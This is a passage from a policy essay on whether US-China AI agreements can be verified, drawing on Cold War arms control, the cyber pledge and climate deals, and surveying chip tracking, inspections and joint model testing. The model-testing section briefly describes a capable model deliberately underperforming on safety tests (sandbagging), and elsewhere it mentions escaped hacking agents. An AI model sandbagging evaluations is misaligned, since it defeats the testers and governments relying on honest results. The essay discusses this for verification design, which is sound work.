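In April 1972, six weeks before the Moscow summit, the same three governments opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. It bans developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It took effect in 1975, and most countries have joined. Its members hold a review conference about every five years.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme instead of closing it. Part of the work took place inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian organisation for developing drugs. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible.

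Clearer evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. The convention gave nobody a right to inspect a suspicious laboratory. A government could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

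The lack of checks also misled Soviet scientists. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States was running a secret programme too. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991 and finding no sign of one. The United States had given up its biological weapons more than 20 years earlier, but Soviet officials who assumed it was lying had a reason to keep lying about their own programme.

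### A weaker copy of the naval agreement

The American and Chinese defence ministries signed their own maritime safety agreement in January 1998. The Americans avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations, but they borrowed much of the Soviet agreement's content, including private annual consultations. The 1998 agreement was three years old when the Hainan collision happened. In 2014 and 2015 the ministries added rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft, and the wording on aiming weapons and radar was much the same as in the Soviet agreement.

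The U.S. Naval Institute gives several reasons why similar rules between the United States and China worked less well. The two countries disagree about where foreign forces may operate, because China claims more control over the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast than the United States accepts. Videos of dangerous encounters now circulate publicly, so a Chinese admiral would find it much harder to admit a pilot's mistake. The encounters may also be deliberate. Samuel Paparo, who now commands American forces in the Pacific, has said he believes Beijing ordered its crews to be more aggressive so that the Americans would leave.

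Pentagon figures support Paparo. The department counted about 300 risky encounters between September 2021 and October 2023, although the total seems to include some with allies' aircraft. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), an American official said in April 2024 that unsafe encounters had become less common in recent months and that the Americans had not changed their own behaviour. The maritime talks had resumed only that week, so they can't have caused the decline. Orders from Beijing after Biden and Xi met in Woodside are a more likely explanation. If so, the rules were not the problem, because Chinese crews could follow them when their leaders wanted them to.

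### August 2022

Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) listed eight countermeasures. Beijing cancelled three military channels: calls between regional commanders, defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. It also suspended the climate change talks and cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, cross-border crime and drugs.

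Beijing restored these channels one at a time. Climate talks resumed in 2023, and at Woodside that November, Xi agreed to reopen military contacts. Defence policy officials met in January 2024. The maritime group met in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April 2024, for the first time since December 2021 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). Paparo spoke with a Chinese regional commander that September, 25 months after Beijing had cancelled the calls. CBS News' *U.S. and Chinese military commanders hold rare phone call* describes this as the first such call in several years.

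The maritime talks have since continued under a new American president. In April 2025 they went ahead the same week as large Chinese drills around Taiwan, according to KOB's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security*. This tested the talks less than the events of 2022 did, because China was holding the drills and had no American visit to punish. The group met again in November 2025 and May 2026. At its latest session, in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, officers reviewed the past year's encounters and agreed on the agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

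The U.S. Naval Institute suggests that Beijing can easily suspend the maritime talks because only the defence ministries signed the agreement, while the US-Soviet agreement bound both governments. But Beijing also suspended the climate talks, which had the presidents' backing. It appears to have chosen to suspend talks that Washington valued and that China could do without for a while. So a presidential endorsement might not protect the AI incident channel either.

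The 2022 list included nothing on trade with the United States, so placing the AI dialogue with the trade negotiators may give it some protection in a dispute over Taiwan. That placement also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs.

### Climate targets without a partner

In November 2014 Obama and Xi jointly announced targets for their countries' emissions. The White House promised to cut US net greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that about 20% of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then.

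The United States missed its target, with emissions in 2025 only 18% below the 2005 level, according to an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group. China has done better, reaching a non-fossil share of 21.7% by 2025, five years early, according to figures in Carbon Brief. Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* puts the country's emissions to September 2025 slightly below a peak in early 2024, though they could still rise before 2030.

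China kept to its climate targets while the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Wang and Bland argue in *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation* that agreements between the two countries and strong policies at home reinforce each other. China's experience suggests that the policies at home mattered more. Its cities had filthy air, and its companies made money from solar panels and batteries, so Beijing had good reasons to continue regardless of what Washington did.

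The joint talks were less resilient than the Chinese policy. A declaration from the 2021 Glasgow climate summit stalled because of wider disputes, according to CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation*. The two climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, revived the effort with their *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* in November 2023, the day before the Woodside summit. Their successors convened a working group in Washington in May 2024 and in China that September. The group does not appear to have met since Trump returned to office.

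Wang and Bland point out that California, which made its own climate agreement with China's planning agency in 2013, has kept cooperating through several of these breaks. This is possible partly because Beijing gains little by punishing a state government for what a Speaker of the House does.

### The promise to stop stealing trade secrets

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The American government had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, and Xi's visit to Washington gave both sides a deadline.

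The best-known evidence on whether China complied is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It examined 72 groups of hackers that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American organisations' networks. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives monthly figures of more than 70 active break-ins in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. A break-in can last for months and is counted in each of them, so the monthly figures for the whole period add up to far more than 262.

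Security executives and government advisers concluded that China seemed to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But active break-ins fell by about 30 before July 2015 and by about 35 afterwards, so nearly half of the decline came at least two months before the promise. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that Beijing might have wanted to avoid embarrassment.

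FireEye offered other explanations for the decline. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for themselves, which may have stopped some of them from stealing secrets on the side. Public reports in 2013 had exposed one military hacking unit in detail. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with economic espionage, a case that John Carlin, who led this work at the department, recounted in MIT Technology Review. The officers never stood trial, but the charges showed that the United States could identify individual hackers.

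These explanations are hard to separate from the promise, because the threat of sanctions probably helped produce both the promise and the decline. FireEye could also see only its own clients and investigations, so its numbers would have fallen if hackers had simply become better at hiding.

Thirteen of the hacking groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. This would break the promise if the data went to a Chinese competitor, but not if it went to the Chinese air force, and FireEye couldn't tell from the break-in who received it.

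Officials from the Trump administration and China reaffirmed the promise in October 2017. Five months later the US trade representative reported that Chinese commercial hacking had continued. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials called the campaign a violation of the 2015 promise. China denied the accusation, and no court has tested the evidence because the men have not been arrested. The Trump administration was also fighting a trade war by then, which gave it a reason to publicise violations. Still, the promise probably did not restrain Chinese hackers for more than two or three years.

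### The cases side by side

| | Same words? | Survived a new leader or a crisis? | Officials kept meeting? | Entered law or doctrine? | Each side could check? | Did they keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | No regular body | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from leaks |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for decades | Yes, in naval orders | Yes | Mostly |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes | Only on paper | Yes | Yes in the US; the Soviet programme contradicted it | No | The Soviet Union did not |
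| Maritime talks, 1998 | Yes | Not in 2022; yes in 2025 | With long gaps | Partly, from 2014 | Mostly | Unevenly |
| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Yes | Reaffirmed in 2017, then broke down | Not after 2017 | No clear sign | Partly | For a few years at most, by the American account |
| Climate, 2014–2023 | Yes | The talks did not | With long gaps | Lasting in China, reversed in the US | Yes | China so far; the US did not |

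All six agreements pass the first test, which is having matching texts, so this test cannot help predict which promises last. The same limit applies to September 2026, when the clearest progress was the nearly identical texts on AI.

Agreements seem to hold better when breaches are easy to detect, but easy detection is not enough. By far the worst breach was of the biological weapons convention, where breaches were hardest to detect. But the United States missed its emissions target even though American officials knew that everyone could measure the country's emissions.

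Regular meetings generally matter less than their advocates suggest. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty lasted without them, and Soviet diplomats attended review conferences for the Biological Weapons Convention while their government was violating it. Meetings probably help most when small breaches are common and each one needs a response, as with incidents at sea between the US and Soviet navies.

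Whether both sides gained from an agreement better explains whether it lasted. The test ban reduced fallout on the testing countries' own citizens, and the naval agreement made both sides less likely to lose a ship in a collision. Under the cyber pledge, China had to give up a useful practice, stealing trade secrets for its companies, while the United States said it didn't do this anyway. In return, China got relief from the threat of sanctions, so it had less reason to comply once Washington imposed tariffs for other reasons. In the maritime talks, China may gain from some risk of accidents if that risk discourages American patrols.

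The two most durable agreements also stayed fairly independent of other disputes. That observation is partly circular, because the main evidence that an agreement was independent is that it survived the disputes. A fairer measure would be how governments set an agreement up, for example whether specialists ran it in private. The Incidents at Sea Agreement does well on that measure. The maritime talks also consist of officers meeting in private, but Beijing cancelled them.

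### Why six cases prove little

If two of six agreements last, and an unrelated feature also appears in two of the six, there is a one in 15 chance that the feature appears in exactly the two that lasted. Someone who examines four such features has about a 24% chance of finding at least one perfect match. Six cases can therefore suggest which features to investigate, but they can't show which one made agreements last.

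The results may also depend on which rival the United States was dealing with, and this explanation is just as hard to rule out. Both clear successes were with Moscow, and all three agreements between the United States and China did worse. The Soviet agreements may have had better designs, or the two superpowers may have been more careful after coming close to nuclear war over Cuba, in which case the same designs could fail between Washington and Beijing. The 1998 US-China agreement copied a Soviet one and had weaker results, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

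The choice of cases also introduces bias. Governments sign the agreements they find easiest to keep, so a list of signed agreements leaves out the harder bargains that were never signed. People still study the Incidents at Sea Agreement largely because it lasted, while dozens of working groups have been forgotten.

Secret breaches create a more serious bias, because they make broken agreements look successful. In 1978 a scholar could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because it had survived Nixon's resignation and nobody had proved a violation, but the Soviet Union was secretly violating it. At least one agreement that looks sound today could also have been breached in secret.

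### How far AI resembles these cases

Lonergan expects the Cold War record to offer some lessons for AI, but warns that today's rivalry and the technology create new difficulties. Each of the six cases resembles a different part of the AI problem.

The naval agreement is the best model for accidents between armed machines. If American and Chinese drone boats meet near Taiwan, each side can see how close the other came and whether it switched on its fire-control radar, whatever software controls the boats. The two navies could apply their existing rules to drones without revealing any code. The agreement is a much weaker model for an AI agent that hacks into a power company. A destroyer flies a flag and has a captain whom an admiral can punish, but the agent may be running on rented servers in a third country, and the company that built it may never have dealt with either navy.

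An escaped agent is more like fallout, because it can cross borders and harm the country that produced it. A version of the 1963 bargain might ban companies from testing hacking agents on computers connected to the internet but allow tests in sealed laboratories. This ban would be harder to verify, because every atmospheric explosion left debris that other countries could collect, while outsiders would notice a careless AI test only if something went wrong. China's refusal to sign in 1963 is also a warning, because any country behind in AI will distrust a limit that takes effect after the leader has finished its own experiments.

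The biological weapons convention is the most worrying comparison for a promise not to build something. Fermenters can produce either vaccine or anthrax, and AI chips are just as versatile. Training the largest models is at least harder to hide, because it takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city. But a government can copy a finished model onto a few drives and keep it anywhere. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for a long time despite having tens of thousands of employees, so it isn't safe to assume that somebody would reveal a hidden AI programme.

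The cyber pledge is closest to the AI talks in subject and in the governments involved. Compliance depended on motive, which outsiders couldn't observe, and an AI promise would have the same weakness if it covered only "serious" incidents or "major" military actions. Beijing had to forgo stolen secrets to keep the cyber pledge. The incident channel has the advantage that a warning about an escaped agent could also protect the country that sends it, by preventing a retaliatory strike.

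Climate change resembles AI in that both countries would suffer if they failed to manage it, and each would like the other to do more. But slowing AI research might leave a country behind militarily, while burning less coal doesn't. China kept its climate promise partly because clean energy became a profitable industry. Customer demand could similarly support some AI safety measures, since a bank won't want an agent that ignores its instructions, but it wouldn't support a commitment to keep a powerful model out of the armed forces.

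## How could either side check that the other keeps an AI promise?

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect laboratories, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which put foreign inspectors at factory gates. Each country could then count the other's missiles, although they still distrusted each other.

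Verification lowers the amount of trust an agreement needs. In the earlier example of two suspicious states, a sincere state would cooperate only if it put the probability *t* that its rival was sincere at 67% or more, because cooperating with a cheat left it with nothing. Suppose verification gives it a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough to fall back on mutual hostility, which is worth 2. Cooperating is then worth 4*t* + 2*d*(1 − *t*), while holding back is still worth 2 + *t*, so the state needs *t* to be at least (2 − 2*d*)/(3 − 2*d*). This threshold is 58% if *d* is 30%. If *d* is 76%, it is 32%, so the state could cooperate even with a rival it considered probably insincere.

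### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered missiles with conventional warheads too, so inspectors didn't have to work out which ones were nuclear.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each declared their missiles, launchers and bases, and sent inspectors to check the other's declarations. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) describes how inspectors counted the equipment at declared sites, watched crews destroy 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, and returned to confirm that the sites had closed. Each side could also visit formerly declared sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first and 10 by the end. By June 1994, American teams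 had made about 450 of these inspections, and Soviet and Russian teams about 270.

Each side also kept up to 30 inspectors living outside one of the other's missile plants. At Magna, Utah, the Soviets checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The Americans chose Votkinsk, near the Urals, which had made the banned SS-20 and was now making the permitted, longer-range SS-25. *A Status Report on INF Inspections* notes that the two missiles looked very similar from outside, which is why Washington wanted inspectors there permanently. From 1990 the Americans used an X-ray scanner to tell the missiles apart in their closed canisters, so they could check the promise without seeing the whole design.

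All inspections stopped on 1 June 2001, though the ban continued, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. From 2013, American officials complained to Moscow about a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia repeatedly denied breaking the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Inspectors might not have caught the missile, because their short-notice visits covered only sites that Moscow had once declared. American intelligence found it without inspections, but Moscow could dismiss the evidence because only Washington had seen it.

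### Which AI promises leave traces?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School's AI governance group, Harack, Trager and colleagues sorted possible agreements by how well states could check them. Governments could already check a deal to share knowledge of AI risks, if the sender accepted that the other side might misuse what it learned. They couldn't yet check rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious work. The prospects for checking agreements on AI weapons were "very limited" at the time of the report and would still be "limited" after five years.

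How easily a promise can be checked depends mostly on what it covers. Chips and data centres are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips at the factory. Chinese chipmakers would have to open their plants too. Test results are harder to check because they are only files, and a company could produce them with a different model from the one it sells.

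It is almost impossible to tell from the outside whether a human makes the decisions in a weapons system. An American inspector could watch a Chinese drone boat find a target and wait for an officer to press a button. That evening the crew could load software that doesn't wait, and the boat would look the same. A log of every button press wouldn't prove that officers were using their own judgment, because an officer who always accepts the machine's advice also leaves a log full of approvals.

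The INF negotiators avoided a similar problem by banning a type of missile instead of one use of it. The two navies could likewise agree to keep armed drone boats a certain distance from each other's ships, since radar can measure that distance. This would be cruder than a promise to keep humans in control, and it would rule out some harmless patrols, but each side would know when the other had broken it.

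### Four things to find out

Suppose both governments promised that no company would release a very large model before testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, breaks the problem of checking such a promise into what amount to four questions.

- Did the company train and run its models in the way it reported?
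- Do those models pass the agreed tests?
- Are its known data centres doing any large job that it hasn't reported?
- Does anyone have a large hidden data centre?

A government that wants to cheat will look for the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 76% chance of catching unreported work at a known data centre but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden one, the government would build a hidden one, and inspectors would have only about a 10% chance of catching it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly concludes that monitoring declared chips can't rule out work in secret data centres.

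The main proposals answer different questions and expose different secrets.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Little beyond location and size | Yes, and it needs no permission |
| Power records | Heavy, steady electricity use | Activity at factories and military sites | Utilities have the data, but the two governments don't share it |
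| Chip location checks | Chips far from their declared site | Where the owner keeps its chips | As a prototype |
| Chip activity records | What code and data a chip used | The model itself, if the security fails | In part, but probably hackable |
| Meters and network taps | Unreported work at a known site | Data traffic, if someone tampers with the device | Not as a working system |
| Inspectors | Missing, extra or fake chips | Layout, suppliers and nearby equipment | For export controls, but not under a US-China AI agreement |
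| Joint model testing | Dangerous abilities in the model supplied | Test questions and the model's weaknesses | In a British pilot |
| Whistleblowers | Breaches that employees know about | Anything the employee knows | In some countries, but not as a joint programme |

### Finding the buildings

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. These data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. A building of only 2,000 square metres might have an array of tall cooling towers, which normally serve much larger buildings. Smaller data centres are harder to identify, because one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One image-recognition program found every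 data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

Finding a data centre is also easier than accounting for every chip. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but it had matched only 15% of the total to particular data centres, partly because it looked only for the biggest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred data centres of the smallest size that satellites reliably find.

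Power records could narrow the search, because AI data centres draw a lot of electricity day and night, but so do paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. A government trying to hide a site could make both methods less reliable. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but even that might escape notice.

### Records from the chips

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a request and timing the reply. Only that chip can answer, because the answer requires a secret key stored inside it. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if a reply over fibre arrives within two milliseconds, the round trip is at most 400 kilometres and the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the owner may have delayed it.

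Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a rudimentary form of location checking already works on H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own version. They warn that unusually fast connections or a hacked server could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Americans want the technology mainly to stop chip smuggling into China. In March 2026, a House of Representatives committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

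Location doesn't reveal what a chip is doing. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would also sign a record of the code and data they used, in a form the owner couldn't alter. Some leading chips already have the necessary security features, but determined attackers could probably get around them. In 2024, by Intel's count, people found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features. Some hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, so eliminating them could mean replacing millions of chips.

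The politics could be as difficult as the engineering. American officials see a chip that reports its location to an American server as a safeguard, but Chinese officials may well see it as a spying device. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chips.

Separate devices might be easier for both sides to accept, because each side could take samples apart before installing them. Power meters would show how hard the chips were working, and network taps would sample the data passing between them. Investigators could then rerun a random piece of the reported training and check whether the results matched. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build such devices within months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because several technical problems remain unsolved and precise monitoring might require a device for every chip.

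The company would still have to let somebody analyse its model. Harack's group proposes a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both governments, where the model and the tests would be brought in and only the verdict released. The idea is attractive, but each side would have to believe that the other had hidden nothing in the building.

### Inspectors and fake servers

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. An inspector who can open a rack and count the chips doesn't need the chips to report anything. Governments also have decades of experience with inspections, including many that failed. In the 1980s, for example, international inspectors concentrated on Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed its secret weapons programme.

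Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly sent the real servers to China and showed inspectors dummy ones with serial-number stickers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the machines run.

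One proposal is to choose a chip at random and give its owner a day or two to send it to the nearest US embassy or another US office. A chip that had already gone to another country would be hard to bring back in time. Video tours would be cheaper than visits, but AI can now generate convincing footage of a data centre in real time.

Inspectors could learn things they weren't sent to find, especially if the data centre is next to military equipment. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to build AI facilities away from sensitive sites. A facility's location is easier to choose before construction than to change afterwards, so following this advice now would be sensible even if an agreement is years away.

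### Testing the other side's model

The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot used hardware designed to let one party test another's model without either seeing the other's secrets. Rival governments would need much stronger security, because each side's intelligence agencies would try to break in.

Even perfect secrecy would not show that the tests covered the right model. A company could submit a weaker version, or train its model to refuse the expected questions and undo that training afterwards. A capable model might deliberately underperform during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack's group recommends opening the testing equipment to scrutiny while keeping some of the questions secret. The company could then check that the equipment wasn't stealing its model, but couldn't prepare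 for every question.

### Employees who might report a breach

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so governments could set them up sooner than most alternatives. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, with narrow questions to protect trade secrets. They found 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a breach, and each decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If the government told only 20 people about the breach, the chance would fall to 18%. Companies may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering, which would make small secret projects easier.

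The assumption that each employee decides independently whether to speak out is also doubtful. Employees who fear the same security service will tend to stay silent together, as the long secrecy of the huge Soviet biological weapons programme suggests.

### Four checks, each 30% reliable

Inspectors can make a fairly poor check useful by repeating it, provided that missing a breach once doesn't make them more likely to miss it again. If one inspection catches a breach 30% of the time, four independent inspections would all miss it about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so at least one would catch it about 76% of the time.

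Dummy servers would break that condition, because a display that fools inspectors in March will probably fool them in June. Suppose half of all cheats have a trick that works every time, and each visit has a 60% chance of catching any one of the others. One visit would catch 30% of all cheats, four visits would catch only 49%, and no number of visits would catch more than half. The same problem arises if inspectors always give advance notice, or always visit the declared building while the forbidden work goes on elsewhere.

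Combining different methods of checking helps. A dummy server might fool an inspector, but it would draw no electricity, so a meter could expose it. Different methods can still all fail if they depend on the same person, such as a site manager who both guides the inspectors and looks after the meters.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each one wrongly indicates a breach 5% of the time, four independent checks will produce at least one false alarm 19% of the time. Washington and Beijing would need a routine way to ask about a suspicious result before making an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and moving to more intrusive checks only if the answer is unsatisfactory.

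### What an exchange of testing practices would supply

The 2026 dialogue has not reached any of this. The exchange Bessent described in November would cover best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

An exchange would mainly help check whether models pass the agreed tests, because the two governments first have to agree on what passing means. If American testers gave a model hacking tools and Chinese testers only asked it questions about hacking, the same model could fail in one country and pass in the other. Specialists could find such differences in a few meetings. They would have to hold back some of their test questions, or companies could train their models to pass.

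The exchange wouldn't show that a company had run the tests or that it had released the same model it tested. It also wouldn't reveal unreported work at a known data centre or help anyone find a hidden one. A description of good practice couldn't show that either country's armed forces keep humans in charge of their weapons. These gaps matter less for now because neither government has promised the other that its companies will test anything. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two sides discuss what developers must do before release, which could lead to a promise worth checking.

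As a practical next step, both sides could test the same model. Anyone can download many of China's best models, so American and Chinese specialists could each run the same tests on one of them and compare results without either government revealing a secret. If the results differed, the specialists would know that the tests needed work before an agreement depended on them. This would be harder with American models because the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed and don't offer them in China. Chinese specialists would have to rely on results they couldn't reproduce.

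## Why do the two governments talk while they compete, and who objects?

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI talks, so Bessent's department was tightening the restrictions Beijing resents most while he promoted a dialogue on shared risks.

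Talking is compatible with competing. The United States wants to stay ahead of China, and China wants to catch up, but both want to avoid an accident along the way.

### What each side hopes to gain

Neither government can prevent every AI disaster by controlling its own companies. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, expected Chinese models to soon match the best American ones at hacking, and someone could misuse either country's models anywhere. The two governments share an interest in avoiding disaster, but Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together".

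Talks also provide information. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July that talking shows Americans where China is going with AI and what has failed there (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would also give Chinese security officials a good reason to keep their engineers from attending.

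Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues, in terms both governments could accept, that each should be able to see what the other is doing about safety. If neither can, he says, each will assume that its rival is sacrificing safety for speed and will have an excuse to do the same.

China can also gain standing abroad from the talks. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and presents its open models as a benefit to poorer countries. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reports that Zhou Bo, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said progress with Washington could set a useful example for international AI dialogue. The United States gains less prestige because it rejects most of the international bodies where it could use it.

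Each side also hopes for leverage. Bessent said in May that the United States would not be having the same discussions if China were ahead, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Beijing has reason to think good relations can bring other benefits. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) reports that Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" and that a package worth more than $14 billion was still under White House review in September.

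### Copied models

In early September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale. The alleged method is distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The company can then acquire some of the stronger model's skills without paying for all the research behind them.

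In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to its scale and to the methods China-based companies allegedly used to get around American restrictions. These included "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, "likely with Chinese government awareness", a phrase that stops short of accusing Beijing of ordering the campaign.

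The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek had released both. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The discrepancy doesn't refute the general accusation, but a Chinese official disputing the report would probably start with it.

China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. It said that companies everywhere use distillation, that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington was seeking a "computing power monopoly" (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In the same statement, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished the companies, and it offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI risk. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, also called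 for cooperation that day, though she said she hadn't read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026).

The dispute didn't stop the talks, but it gave each side's statements about safety more than one possible meaning. When Americans say that a Chinese model is dangerous, they may mean that it helps hackers, that its makers copied it, or that it is taking customers from American companies.

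### The chip rule before Shenzhen

The United States bars sales of its best AI chips to China. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, and Bessent said in November that it was still the best one China could buy. But Chinese companies could rent American chips over the internet from data centres in other countries.

The November rule restricts those rentals. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in a unit regulators use to rate chips, is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100s. The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand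 and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling to China.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. That deadline is about five weeks after the trade truce expires.

Beijing objected on 17 November. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked it to return to consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Xi still met Trump two days later.

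Bessent told CNBC after the meeting that a promise to involve humans in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported. He is right that a country can require an officer to approve an air campaign without giving up any chips. But keeping the promise becomes a military disadvantage if human approval slows a navy in combat. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nuclear weapons are probably the only military field where both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

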